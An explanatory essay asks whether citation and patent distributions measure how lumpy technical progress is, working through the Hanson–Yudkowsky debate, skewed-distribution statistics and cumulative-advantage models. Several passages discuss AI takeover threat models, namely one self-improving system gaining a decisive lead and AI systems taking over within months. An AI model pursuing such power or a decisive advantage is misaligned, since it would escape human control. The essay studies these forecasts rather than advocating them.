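# Can citation and patent distributions reveal the size of technical breakthroughs?

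## What citations and patents record, and what the size of an advance can mean

Science and engineering leave two large public records, papers and patents, both of which list the earlier work they cite. Most papers receive a handful of citations or none, while a few receive thousands. Similarly, a small share of patents earns most of the money that patents make. A citation distribution shows how unevenly citations are spread by giving the share of papers or patents in a group that received each number of citations.

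Some people who forecast the development of artificial intelligence (AI) use these distributions as evidence on whether progress comes in a few large advances or many small ones. The economist Robin Hanson calls this property lumpiness, and takes citation counts as a sign that AI research is not unusually lumpy. A team that makes a discovery worth years of ordinary work might get far ahead of the rest, but no team does if progress comes in small steps scattered over many laboratories. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* argues that a "decisive strategic advantage" for one party would probably require such a large jump, so the case for planning around that outcome depends on how likely large jumps are. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that if rivals can easily reproduce an innovation, another laboratory soon catches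 up.

### Performance, economic value and influence

The "size" of an advance can mean how much it improves a measured capability, how much it is worth in money or welfare, or how much it changes later work.

Performance looks like the simplest of these to measure. AI Impacts expresses a jump in performance as the number of years of earlier progress that would have produced the same gain. By this measure, an improvement in chess programs in 2007 was worth a bit over five years. But the same advance can have several sizes on one measure. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compares the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM design. To predict text equally well, the LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing power at a modest level of quality and 29 times as much at a higher one. At the computing budgets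 of 2017, the gap estimated from the paper's fitted curves was about 77 times.

Economists prefer to measure value. Trajtenberg (1985), in *The Welfare Analysis of Product Innovations with an Application to CT Scanners*, equated the magnitude of an innovation with the welfare it adds:

ΔW = W(Sₜ) − W(Sₜ₋₁)

Here S is the set of products on sale, with their qualities and prices, and W is the net benefit to society of having that set. Trajtenberg inferred the worth of each quality from what buyers chose. A radically new product, the kind a study of breakthroughs would need to value, belongs to no existing set. There is nothing to compare it with, so its initial value has to be estimated indirectly. The calculation also leaves out improvements that an innovation leads to in other products.

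Citation counts are supposed to capture influence on later work. In 2026, a result from theoretical computer science showed that this influence can be large even when performance and economic value barely change.

### A tiny speed-up that overturned two assumptions

The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list of n numbers add up to zero. The textbook method takes a number of steps proportional to n². The all-pairs shortest paths problem asks for the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points, and its textbook method takes about n³ steps. Decades of work had reduced these times only slightly, so researchers in fine-grained complexity, the study of exactly how fast a computer can solve a problem, adopted the working hypotheses that nobody could lower either exponent.

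In October 2026, Alman and Vassilevska Williams refuted both in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*. Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, had discovered the key algorithm, which the two authors then simplified, strengthened and extended. The exponent fell from 2 to 1.9992 for 3SUM and from 3 to 2.9995 for APSP.

The new 3SUM algorithm offers almost no improvement in performance. For a list of a million numbers, the new exponent alone would save about 1% of the steps. It would halve the steps only for a list of roughly 10³⁷⁶ numbers, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Even these figures overstate the saving, because they ignore fixed overhead that Alman and Vassilevska Williams call "enormous". For the same reason, the algorithm's direct economic value is, so far, about zero.

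The new algorithm's influence came through reductions, which are recipes for turning one problem into another. Researchers had spent years building them to show that dozens of problems must be hard if 3SUM or shortest paths is hard. But a reduction also means that when the target problem becomes easier, so does every problem that reduces to it. The new algorithm therefore led to faster methods for many problems, including comparing tree-shaped data and packing a knapsack. For other problems, such as finding three points on a line, it led to no faster method but removed the evidence that none exists.

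The next papers emphasized ideas over speed. Karingula and Lovett (2026), in *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP*, deliberately accepted worse exponents in exchange for a simpler argument. Chan, Itakura and colleagues (2026), in *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)*, found a different route to 3SUM that takes about five pages, and used it to refute a related hypothesis about sums of five, seven or any larger odd count of numbers. They wrote that "conceptual understanding and better exposition are perhaps more important than small incremental improvements". But the later improvements were larger than the original one. By November, Essayag and Zabokritskiy (2026), in *Faster Deterministic All-Pairs Shortest Paths with Real Edge Weights*, had lowered the shortest-paths exponent to about 2.993, so the follow-up work had lowered it about thirteen times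 as far as the October paper did. Ranking these advances by how much they lowered the exponent would put the breakthrough well behind the later work.

### Why authors cite

A citation is supposed to show that an author used an idea, method or finding from an earlier paper, but authors often cite for other reasons. They may want to sketch the background of a topic, borrow the authority of a well-known name, or say that somebody was wrong. *What Do Citation Counts Measure?* (2019), a review of research on citing, also includes "bartering", where authors cite colleagues in the hope of being cited in return, and "effort compensation", where they cite a long and barely relevant paper to get some use out of having read it. Bornmann and Leibel (2025) point out in *Citation accuracy, citation noise, and citation bias* that people who evaluate research by counting citations assume that authors cite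 the work they used.

In the studies that Bornmann and Leibel review, up to 50% of citations are routine and add nothing of substance, and up to 40% are meant mainly to persuade. One of those studies surveyed 9,380 authors about 17,154 citations they had made, and 54% of the citations had little or no influence on their work.

Casual citations, the least informative kind, seem to go disproportionately to papers that are already well known. If authors spread them evenly, the ranking of papers by citations would change little. In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort the citations in 1,746 papers from leading 2025 conferences on language processing. Its labels agreed moderately well with those of human readers. About 21% of the citations supported the cited work, 19% contrasted with it, and 60% merely mentioned it. The works merely mentioned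 typically had about 670 citations already, compared with 322 for the works that authors argued with or tried to beat. Software may strengthen this tendency. When Liu and colleagues asked six language models to fill in missing citations, the models picked works 1.3 to 4.5 times as highly cited as the ones human authors had chosen.

### What a patent is, and who adds its citations

A patent gives its owner the right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention, usually for up to twenty years from the application. In return, the owner publishes how the invention works. Patent offices grant patents only for inventions that are new and not obvious, so they compare each application with earlier patents and publications, which lawyers call prior art. Most patent citations come from that comparison.

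Patent citations differ from citations in papers. Applicants supply some of them, and in the United States they must disclose any relevant prior art they know about. Their attorneys add others, considering how the patent would hold up in court. Patent examiners add more after their own search, and at the European Patent Office they supply most of the citations. The inventor may never have heard of a patent the examiner cited. Bornmann and Leibel cite an estimate that up to half of a patent's citations may not reflect any transfer of knowledge.

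Even so, a forward citation, which a patent receives from a later patent, shows that somebody considered the earlier invention relevant. Unlike papers, patents also have a private value, which is what the right is worth to its owner, and it varies enormously from one patent to the next. Private value is narrower than the welfare that Trajtenberg wanted to measure, because it excludes what customers and imitators gain. Some advances also never enter the patent record. Most countries refuse patents on mathematical methods as such, so the 3SUM result, though influential, could not appear in it.

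### Skewed distributions, and how to describe them

A hypothetical group of ten papers has 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 20 and 160 citations. The median is 2.5 and the average is 20, which only one paper exceeds. That paper, the top 10% of the group, has 80% of the 200 citations. This percentage is called a top share, and it is the quickest way to describe how much a few cases dominate.

Real citation counts come in far larger groups, and statisticians describe them with smooth curves. The most common choice is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. It arises when many independent factors multiply. Chatterjee (2014), in *Socio-economic inequalities*, gives the standard derivation: start with a quantity x₀ and multiply it by a random factor ε at every step. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum,

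log xₜ = log x₀ + log ε₀ + log ε₁ + … + log εₜ₋₁

and sums of many independent random terms tend towards a bell curve. The width of that curve, written σ, sets the inequality. With σ = 1.14, a case one σ above the middle is about three times as large as the median case, and a case two σ above it is about ten times as large.

Other quantities have a power-law tail, which means that for very large x

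P(X > x) ∝ x^(−α)

The exponent α is the tail index. With α = 1.5, each time the threshold doubles, about 35% of the cases above the old threshold are also above the new one, however high the threshold already is. Under a lognormal, each further doubling removes a larger share than the last. The lower the tail index, the more the largest cases dominate, and at α = 1 or below the theoretical average is infinite. Chatterjee notes that the multiplying process that produces a lognormal yields a power law instead if the quantity cannot fall below some minimum.

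The shares below follow from the formulas if the power law holds over the whole range, not only in the tail.

| Distribution | Share of top 1% | Share of top 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Lognormal, σ = 0.5 | 3% | 22% |
| Lognormal, σ = 1.14 | 12% | 44% |
| Lognormal, σ = 2 | 37% | 76% |
| Power law, α = 2 | 10% | 32% |
| Power law, α = 1.5 | 22% | 46% |
| Power law, α = 1.1 | 66% | 81% |

Traag (2022), in *Citation models and research evaluation*, reviews attempts to fit such curves to citations. Early work found power laws with a tail index between 1.5 and 2. A later study divided each paper's count by the average for its field and year, and found a lognormal with σ of about 1.14. Traag considers the lognormal the most reasonable description, and suspects that the heavier tails mostly appear when researchers pool papers from different groups, such as different years. The choice of curve matters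 to a forecaster who worries about a sudden leap, because that forecaster cares mostly about the very rare papers. In the table, the lognormal with σ = 1.14 and the power law with α = 1.5 give the top 10% nearly the same share, but the power law gives the top 1% almost twice as much as the lognormal does.

### The same advances, two histories

Even knowing the true size of every advance in a field would not settle whether progress looks smooth or sudden, because the same advances can arrive in different orders. For example, fifteen advances might raise performance by 32 points over four years: one worth 8 points, two worth 4 each, four worth 2 each and eight worth 1 each.

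| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth history | 8 (one advance of 8) | 8 (two of 4) | 8 (four of 2) | 8 (eight of 1) |
| Jumpy history | 4 (four of 1) | 4 (four of 1) | 4 (two of 2) | 20 (two of 2, two of 4, one of 8) |

Both histories have the same distribution of sizes, and in both the largest advance supplies a quarter of the total. But in the jumpy one, the fourth year brings as much progress as five years at the earlier rate. The distribution doesn't show this difference because it omits the dates. The interval of measurement also matters. Measured monthly, the first year of the smooth history would be one leap of 8 points and eleven months without progress. A company can also produce a jump without any large advance by saving up many small improvements for one release.

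The sizes of advances still affect how likely a large gain in a single year is. If all 32 points came from 1-point advances that arrived independently, 20 of them would rarely fall in the same year.

AI may be an example of the opposite case, in which large advances lie behind a smooth curve. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of the efficiency gains they could reconstruct, counted on a logarithmic scale, to two changes. One was the switch to the transformer, and the other was a better rule for dividing computing power between a larger model and more training data. The benefit of both grows with computing power, and the computing power used to train notable models was growing about fourfold a year. Two discoveries could therefore look like a long run of steady improvement. However, the 88% figure depends on a bold extrapolation. Epoch AI notes that the experiments stopped at around 10¹⁸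 calculations per training run, while the conclusions reach up to 10²³.

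## The case that citation counts show AI progress is not unusually uneven

Hanson's use of citation counts grew out of a long dispute with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI. In 2008 they debated the future of AI on their shared blog. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts that Hanson expected something like the Industrial Revolution, in which many people improve many technologies over decades. Yudkowsky thought AI might go from roughly human ability to far beyond it in anywhere from a few hours to a few years. This scenario, which became known as "foom", is local as well as fast, because one system leaves everyone else behind, including all other AI systems.

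Hanson mostly disputes the claim that the change would be local. He too expects rapid change once AI can replace nearly all human workers, but across the whole world. The difference affects what safety research can achieve. Hanson points out that designing an AI whose values won't drift might protect the world if there is only one main system. With many systems of similar ability, somebody would also have to make sure all the others were safe, which would take strong global governance.

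### AlphaGo Zero and the earthquake reply

In October 2017 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, presented AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go only by playing against itself. After three days it was better than any human. Yudkowsky, in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted this as evidence for his side of the debate with Hanson. As he understood Hanson, an AI's ability depends mainly on accumulated knowledge and on specialized components that many companies supply, so no single laboratory should get far ahead. But AlphaGo Zero used none of the knowledge of Go that humans had built up over centuries, and it played better than the versions before it. Its design was also simpler, with one neural network instead of two. In about two years, Go programs had gone from never having come close to beating a professional to being far better than any human, and this had not required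 any program to redesign itself. Yudkowsky conceded that Go is a closed system, which makes self-play possible, and that AlphaGo was clearly not a general AI.

Hanson replied that one unusually large gain in AI shouldn't much change anyone's estimate of how the sizes of such gains are distributed, just as one unusually large earthquake shouldn't much change the estimate for earthquakes. He added that two large gains in a row would be stronger evidence.

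How good this reply is depends on how long the record is. If sizes above some threshold x_min follow a power law, the usual estimate of the tail index from n events is

α̂ = n / Σ ln(xᵢ / x_min)

With a tail index of 1.5, about one event in a thousand is at least 100 times as large as the threshold. If the estimate of 1.5 came from 1,000 earlier events, one more event 100 times the threshold lowers it only to 1.49. If it came from 20, the same event lowers it to 1.17, which implies a much more uneven distribution. Seismologists have long records, but AI had a much shorter history in 2017, so AlphaGo Zero could reasonably change an estimate based on AI alone. Hanson's reply is stronger if the record includes research in other fields, but then AI has to resemble those fields, which is what he and Yudkowsky disagreed about.

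His remark about two gains in a row holds up well. Suppose an ordinary field has a large gain in one year out of ten on average, and an exceptional field in one year out of two. An ordinary field would then have at least one large gain in 65% of decades, and an exceptional field in almost all of them, so seeing one favors the view that AI is exceptional by only 1.5 to 1. Large gains in two consecutive years would occur in 8% of decades in an ordinary field and 86% in an exceptional one, so seeing them favors that view by about 11 to 1. This calculation assumes the gains are independent, but AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero came from the same laboratory and shared many ideas, so they hardly count as two.

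### The argument and the test Hanson proposed

Yudkowsky returned to AlphaGo Zero in a podcast with the writer Sam Harris, and asked what would change Hanson's mind "short of the world actually ending". Hanson answered in March 2018 with a test that anyone could run on existing data. The reasoning behind it has four premises:

1. Larger advances gain more citations than smaller ones.
2. A field with more uneven progress should therefore have more unequal citations.
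3. Citation distributions look nearly the same in most fields, once researchers divide each paper's count by the average for its field and year.
4. The main reason to expect one AI team to leap far ahead of the others is that AI progress is unusually uneven.

If all four are true, AI is probably not exceptional, and nobody should expect one team to leap far ahead.

Because the argument compares fields with one another, it can tolerate a great deal of careless citing. If half the citations in both physics and AI mean nothing, a real difference between the two fields should still be visible, though fainter. Citations also don't have to be proportional to the size of an advance, as long as the relation between the two is about the same in every field. Hanson started from research on innovation in general, which he read as showing that most of the value comes from many small innovations. He accepted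 exceptions such as nuclear weapons, but he thought computer science had followed the general pattern so far, so he needed citations only to test whether AI departs from it.

However, the conclusion does not follow from the premises alone. Citations could at best show how much an advance influenced later work, while a team that leaps ahead does so in performance. The 3SUM algorithm had a great deal of influence but hardly improved performance. Hanson's argument requires influence and performance gains to go together at least roughly, on average over a field.

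The test was to look for unusually unequal citations in recent machine learning research, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data. Hanson thought there was enough data to test even the claim that only machine learning was exceptional, and only in the previous five years. He expected its citations to be not much more unequal than those of most fields through history, but he gave no figures for machine learning. A large difference would be easy to see. If machine learning had a σ of 2 instead of the typical 1.14, the top 1% of its papers would hold about three times the usual share of citations.

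Hanson deserves credit for naming a result that would have counted against him. The result he expected would be weaker evidence, because it supports him only if uneven progress makes citations more unequal, and it covers only published research. In a note added on March 24, he wrote that citations might depend only on how an advance ranks within its own field. The best paper of the year would then get about the same number of citations whether it was slightly or vastly better than the next one, and every field would have the same citation distribution however uneven its progress. Hanson called this "a surprising outcome" and wanted clear evidence before accepting it. On March 27 he added that patents might be more directly relevant, and asked whether their values and citations are more unequal in AI than elsewhere. A patent's private value is measured in money, so it doesn't depend on what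 other authors cite.

### From citations to a date for human-level AI

By September 2019 Hanson was speaking with more confidence. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he named citations as one of the best and most concrete measures of lumpiness. He said they are equally lumpy in every field and period, even in mathematics, where a few deep results seem to support everything else. He also said the distribution is "not that lumpy", because the most cited papers "constitute a relatively small fraction of the total citations".

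Whether the most-cited papers hold a small fraction of citations depends on how many papers one includes. Under the typical lognormal, the top 10% hold nearly half of all citations, but the top one in ten thousand hold only about 0.5%. The smaller group is more relevant, because a leap by one team would presumably come from one advance or a few. Under a power law with a tail index of 1.5, the same group would hold 4.6%, about nine times as much.

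In 2018 Hanson had argued that AI progress is no more uneven than progress in other fields. In the interview he also claimed that research in general is not very uneven, which is harder to infer from citations. Suppose that an advance has to be four times as large to gain twice the citations. The comparison between fields would still hold, because the same rule applies to all of them. But the top 1% of advances would account for 48% of all progress, even though the top 1% of papers had only 12% of the citations.

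Hanson used the claim to argue that human-level AI was far away, probably by a century or more. If AI arrived in one lump at a random moment, and the average wait were two centuries, the chance of it arriving in any given year, including the next, would be 1 in 200. He thought that might be high enough to justify preparing at once. If progress came in many small steps, the wait would be much more predictable, perhaps 10% longer or shorter than expected, and there would be plenty of warning.

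The mathematics supports him. If AI takes N equal steps that arrive at random, and the average total wait is T years, the standard deviation of the wait is

T / √N

With T = 200 and 100 steps, this gives 20 years, which is Hanson's 10%. The chance that AI arrives within the next 20 years is about 10% if it takes one step and about one in nine million if it takes ten.

But citations contain no information about T. Hanson estimated it from experienced AI researchers' sense of how far their own specialties had come in twenty years. If the true wait were ten years, the same formula would make arrival within about ten years just as predictable. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who took over the gradualist side of the debate from Hanson, now expects very rapid progress very soon and thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Quickly, There's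 No Time*. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. Hanson's century looks much too long today, but mainly because he misjudged the distance, which is little evidence about whether progress is lumpy.

### Whether ordinary unevenness is already enough

In *Lumpiness*, Issa Rice, who keeps a wiki on AI safety, questioned the premise that a leap requires unusual unevenness, asking, "wouldn't the foom argument hold even with typical lumpiness?" Citations are very unequal in every field, and if research is always this uneven, showing that AI is typical may not be reassuring. Rice also imagined a case in which many small insights have little effect until the last one is found, and performance then jumps even though no single insight was large.

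Citation figures give a rough estimate of the lead a team could gain from a single paper. Suppose a field publishes 10,000 papers a year and each paper contributes to progress in proportion to its citations, an assumption that favors Hanson. Under the typical lognormal distribution, the top paper would account for about 0.5% of the year's progress, so a team that had it to itself would be about two days ahead.

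| Papers per year in the field | Lead from the top paper, lognormal with σ = 1.14 | Lead from the top paper, power law with α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2 days | 17 days |
| 100 | 6 weeks | 11 weeks |

If an advance has to be four times as large to gain twice the citations, the two-day lead grows to about four weeks. All of these leads are far shorter than the years of progress that would put one team out of reach. This conclusion depends on the assumption that citations track the size of an advance, and it is weaker for smaller fields. The bottom row is the relevant one for a forecaster who thinks that one narrow problem stands between today's systems and a decisive advantage.

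A lead of a few weeks could still matter a great deal if it grew. Yudkowsky's argument for foom was mostly about self-improvement, in which an AI system does AI research and uses the results to get better at it. An ordinary advance could then have very large consequences. Citation data from other fields can't settle this, because chemists' papers don't speed up their own research in the same way. Hanson's citation argument therefore counts against the idea that AI research has unusually large advances to find, but not against the idea that a small lead could compound.

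Hanson has other arguments against compounding leads. In *AI Risk Again*, his March 2023 restatement, he lists what a local explosion would require. The leading project would have to keep everyone else from using its key innovation while it grew. Its system would have to be far smarter in nearly every important area and able to coordinate its own enormous operations. He grants that the arrival of humans, farming and industry each probably depended on one underlying innovation, but notes that large parts of the world then grew together. In *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), he writes that very lumpy advances are rare, as are technologies that improve abilities broadly and powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for long. A reader objected that lumpiness and breadth are likely to occur together, since an AI that could improve itself would probably bring both. If so, the combination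 is less rare than multiplying their separate probabilities would suggest.

Steven Byrnes disputed the citation argument in *Thoughts on Robin Hanson's AI Impacts interview* (2019). The Poincaré conjecture had gone unproved for about a century when Grigori Perelman, working alone, announced a proof in 2002. Perelman built on ideas from the 1980s, but nobody had known whether those ideas would work or how many steps remained. The Wright brothers also surprised the world with powered flight. Mathematics and engineering have the usual citation distributions, so these distributions are compatible with sudden advances by small private projects. Byrnes concluded that the statistics show only that academic fields are diverse, with many people working on different problems.

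Hanson can accept the examples because his argument doesn't rule out such surprises. It requires that they be rare, and no more common in AI than in mathematics. Perelman's proof also helps his case because it settled one problem without putting Perelman ahead of other mathematicians in everything else. But Byrnes's point about warning is a serious objection to the 2019 interview, in which Hanson inferred from citations that people would see human-level AI coming. Mathematicians in 2001 could have drawn the same inference about the Poincaré conjecture.

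Rice's page also quotes an older definition from 2016, in which Hanson called innovations lumpy when the "gain relative to effort varies over a wide range". Citation counts seem incomplete as a measure of this because they leave out effort. A paper with a hundred times the usual citations may have taken a hundred times the usual work, which would make it large but not lumpy by this definition. A rich laboratory could get ahead by paying for such work even if nobody found a great idea.

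One system might also come to dominate because it does many jobs at once. In *How Lumpy AI Services* (February 2019), Hanson distinguished lumpy innovations from lumpy tasks. Eric Drexler, a researcher on future technologies, had proposed that advanced AI would consist of many narrow services, often from separate firms. Critics replied that one broad system would outperform a collection of narrow ones. If they are right, a few systems could hold most of the power even though thousands of small innovations went into them. Hanson compared this view to the old prediction that capitalism would end in a few giant firms, which he thinks most scholars now reject.

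### Whether a large advance stays with one team

In the 2019 interview, Hanson also described evidence other than citations that would change his mind. Researchers could build systems with different architectures, or overall designs, put varying amounts of effort into them, and measure how much the architecture matters. He said a 10% difference would be useful but would change little. If the difference were a factor of 10 or 100, somebody could find a better architecture and suddenly be far ahead.

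The transformer comes close to meeting this standard, since Gundlach and colleagues found that it saves computing power compared with the older LSTM design. So AI research has produced at least one performance gain of roughly the size that Hanson said would matter. But Google published the design, and its competitors adopted it. In *Foom Update*, from May 2022, Hanson accepted that architecture substantially influenced the new systems, though he saw no clear sign that its influence was greater than in earlier AI. He also observed that the best systems were not much better than the second and third best.

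That observation is more relevant to the danger of a leap than citation counts are, and it fits the record of the original debate. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* compares the predictions the two men made between 2008 and 2013 with what happened over roughly the next fifteen years, and judges that Hanson did slightly better overall. Yudkowsky was right that Cyc, a huge database of hand-written facts that Hanson found promising, would lead nowhere, and that AI would arrive before computer copies of human brains. But he expected AI projects to be so different that an improvement in one would rarely help the others. Hanson expected designs to converge and improvements to spread, and they did. Most laboratories now build on the transformer, and a better transformer helps with speech, images and text. The spread of improvements kept large advances from giving any team a lasting lead, but it depended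 on laboratories publishing their methods or failing to keep them secret.

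## The case that citations measure attention more than achievement

Hanson's first premise is that larger advances gain more citations. Sociologists and historians of science have long offered another explanation for why a few papers receive so many. Researchers can't read everything in their field, so they tend to read and cite work that already has a reputation. Two equally good papers may therefore receive very different numbers of citations. A field's citations could even be very unequally distributed if its advances were all about the same size.

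### Recognition that attracts more recognition

In 1968 the sociologist Robert Merton called this tendency the Matthew effect, after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew about those who have much receiving more. As Azoulay, Stuart and Wang recount in *Matthew* (2012), Merton thought that eminent scientists get more credit than unknown ones would for the same contribution. He used the example of the French Academy, which has only 40 seats. Someone who just missed a seat, and so held what Merton called the "41st chair", might be as talented as the members but had none of their fame.

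Merton believed that fame makes other scientists judge the same work more favorably, and that it attracts money and good students, which help a famous scientist do better work later. Only the first effect raises citations without a matching rise in achievement.

Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, turned the idea into a mathematical model in 1976 and called the process cumulative advantage. In the model, each new paper cites earlier papers with a probability proportional to the citations they already have. According to Traag, if every new paper cites one earlier paper, the citations develop a power-law tail with a tail index of 2, close to what early studies of real citations had found. The papers in the model don't differ in quality, and the most cited are mostly the oldest, which had the most time to accumulate citations.

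Heavily cited papers can attract more citations even if authors aren't impressed by citation counts. Suppose an author picks a paper at random and copies one of its references. A paper that appears in ten times as many reference lists is ten times as likely to be copied. Interviews suggest that many researchers search the literature by following references. Using language models to find citations could strengthen the effect.

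Another sociologist, Nigel Gilbert, argued in the 1970s that authors cite mainly to persuade. Citing a paper that readers already respect makes a claim look stronger, so an author has reason to cite a famous paper over an equally relevant obscure one. *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* makes a similar argument, and adds that even Eugene Garfield, who founded the Science Citation Index, thought that citations reflect a source's usefulness rather than its quality.

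### Two identical papers

Mathematicians study this kind of feedback with an urn. It starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back together with another ball of the same color, and repeats. If each color stands for a paper and each added ball for a citation, the paper that is ahead is more likely to get the next citation. In the general version, a paper with c citations so far receives the next one with probability

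P = (v₀ + c) / Σ(v₀ + cⱼ)

The sum runs over all papers in the group, and v₀ is the weight of a paper with no citations. The first citation makes more difference when v₀ is smaller.

If two identical papers, A and B, have v₀ = 1, each has an even chance of receiving the first citation. If A receives it, A's weight rises to 2 while B's stays at 1, so A receives the second citation with probability 2/3. After two citations the possible splits are 2–0, 1–1 and 0–2, each with probability 1/3. After 100 citations, all 101 possible splits are equally likely. In the long run, one paper therefore ends up with at least 90% of the citations one time in five. If authors chose between the papers by tossing a coin instead, a 90–10 split of 100 citations would practically never occur.

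The result depends heavily on v₀. With v₀ = 10, if A gets the first citation, its chance of getting the second rises only from 50% to 52%. One paper ends up with 90% of the citations less than once in 100,000 trials.

Feedback can also make citation counts very unequal across a large group of identical papers. The table compares the long-run results with the typical citation distribution.

| Process | Share of top 1% | Share of top 10% |
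|---|---|---|
| Identical papers, no feedback, 20 citations on average | 2% | 14% |
| Identical papers, feedback with v₀ = 1 | 6% | 33% |
| Identical papers, feedback with v₀ = 0.5 | 8% | 44% |
| Typical citations (lognormal, σ = 1.14) | 12% | 44% |

If identical papers differed in citations only by luck, then with v₀ = 0.5 the top 10% would hold the same share of citations as they do under the typical lognormal distribution. But the top one in ten thousand would hold only 0.17% of all citations, about a third of their share under the lognormal.

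### Patents that start out equal

In *Patent Citations, the Value of Innovations and Technological Trajectories*, Sanditov (2005) fitted the urn model to patents. The US data covered 50,263 patents that American inventors applied for in 1989 and the 341,365 citations those patents had received by 1999. The average patent had about seven citations, and the most cited had 245. Using a single application year kept older patents from having more time to collect citations.

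With v₀ = 1.1, the model matched the data well for patents with up to about 30 citations, which were 98% of the group. But there were more very highly cited patents than the model predicted. Sanditov therefore replaced the weight v₀ + c with

v₀ + c^β

When β is above 1, a patent's advantage grows faster than its citation count. The best fit for the US patents was v₀ = 2 and β = 1.26. With these values, a patent with 100 citations is about 16 times as likely to receive the next one as a patent with 10, compared with 9 times in the first version of the model. The new model worked for patents with up to about 150 citations, which is all but 0.02% of them. The best β was 1.3 for 61,799 European patents and again 1.26 for US data-processing patents alone.

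Sanditov's model describes a large number of patents with just two numbers and no differences in initial quality. Inventions are "born" equal and become unequal through later development. Sanditov did not conclude that citations are meaningless, because early success can actually make an invention more valuable. When an invention solves an important problem, engineers look for improvements and new uses, and what they find makes the original worth more. Its value also depends on what other people invent. The bicycle boom of the 1890s, for example, needed pneumatic tires and ball bearings.

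If Sanditov is right, citations could measure an invention's eventual economic value well but reveal little about how much it improved performance when it first appeared. This would also weaken the case for a sudden leap by one team, because much of the value would come from years of work by others. But Sanditov assumed that citations reflect value, and engineers who merely followed fashion could have produced the same numbers.

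### Why the curve cannot settle the question

Inventions and papers that differ in merit from the beginning could have produced them too. Return to A and B with v₀ = 1, but suppose now that the papers are not identical and that authors ignore earlier citations. Each new author picks A with a fixed probability x, which reflects how good A is compared with B. Before anyone reads the papers, x could be anything between 0 and 1 with equal likelihood. The chance that A receives the first two citations and B the third is then

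∫₀¹ x²(1 − x) dx = 1/12

In the urn, the same sequence has probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4, which is also 1/12. The two calculations agree for every possible sequence, so even with a complete record of the order in which citations arrived, we could not tell whether A won because it was better or because it was lucky early on.

Large groups have the same problem. Suppose each paper gains citations at its own constant rate, and the rates follow a gamma distribution, a skewed curve that statisticians often use for this purpose. The share of papers that never receive a citation is then

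(1 + m/v₀)^(−v₀)

where m is the average number of citations and v₀ describes how similar the rates are. For a large group of identical papers, the urn gives exactly this formula, and it also gives the same shares of papers with one citation, two citations and so on. The two explanations even fail in the same place. Traag reports that the version with unequal rates fits real citations well except for some extremely highly cited papers, and those were also the cases that Sanditov's first model missed.

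Researchers have often treated a correlation between past and future citations as evidence of cumulative advantage. Traag objects that constant differences between papers would produce the same correlation. If one paper attracts ten citations a year and another attracts one, they have 50 and five after five years, and gain ten and one in the sixth. The paper with more past citations gains more new ones, even though being well known did not bring it any citations.

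Many newer models combine merit and feedback. They give each paper a fitness, meaning its appeal to readers, as the physicist Michael Golosovsky does, and some let existing citations amplify it. In a model by Wang, Song and Barabási that Traag describes, the number of citations a paper eventually receives is proportional to

e^λ − 1

where λ is its fitness. A paper with a fitness of 3 ends up with three times as many citations as a paper with a fitness of 2. The better paper still wins, but the citation counts exaggerate how much better it is.

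Traag argues that nobody can observe the quality of research directly. Citations and the judgment of other scientists are at best signs of it. To measure how much attention matters, researchers have to change a work's visibility without changing the work, or find cases where its visibility changed by chance.

### Songs with several histories

The clearest experiment of this kind is Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), *Experimental study of inequality and unpredictability in an artificial cultural market*, which set up an online market where 14,341 people could download songs they had never heard before. Some participants saw only the songs, while others also saw how many times earlier participants had downloaded each one. The researchers divided those who saw the download counts into separate groups, so each song could succeed or fail separately in each group.

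Stronger social influence made downloads more unequal. It also made success harder to predict, because the same song could be a hit in one group and not in another. If popularity had depended only on quality, every group would have had the same hits. Quality still had some effect, since the best songs seldom failed and the worst seldom succeeded, but almost any outcome was possible for the rest.

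In a later experiment, *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts showed 12,207 participants an inverted popularity ranking. Most songs that falsely appeared popular became popular, and most that falsely appeared unpopular became unpopular. But the inverted ranking did not last across the whole market, partly because the very best songs regained their popularity.

If science works the same way, citations separate excellent papers from terrible ones but are unreliable for the rest. Feedback may well be weaker in science, though, because a researcher who builds on a bad method can lose months, while someone who downloads a bad song loses a few minutes.

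### Papers whose authors became famous

Azoulay and colleagues tested Merton's idea on biologists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American research foundation, appointed as investigators between 1984 and 2003. The appointment is a major honor and comes with a large research budget, so a scientist's work might improve afterwards. The researchers therefore studied papers the scientists had written before their appointment, because fame could change how other people saw those papers but not what was in them.

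Azoulay and colleagues took 3,636 papers that scientists had published before receiving a prestigious appointment and matched them with papers by winners of early-career prizes. Both papers in a pair appeared in the same journal and year, had a similar number of authors, and had gained citations at almost the same pace until the appointment. For papers that were at least two years old at the appointment, the graphs show no gain from the author's new fame. The clearest gain was for papers published the year before it. Over the next ten years, these received on average 24 more citations than their matched papers, which averaged 68. A gain of 35% would move a paper from the 72nd percentile to the 81st, which Azoulay and colleagues consider relatively small.

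Fame mattered more when a paper was hard to judge. The gain in citations was about twice as large in less prestigious journals, and most of it went to papers on relatively new topics. Since breakthroughs often open new topics, fame may distort citations most in the cases forecasters want to measure.

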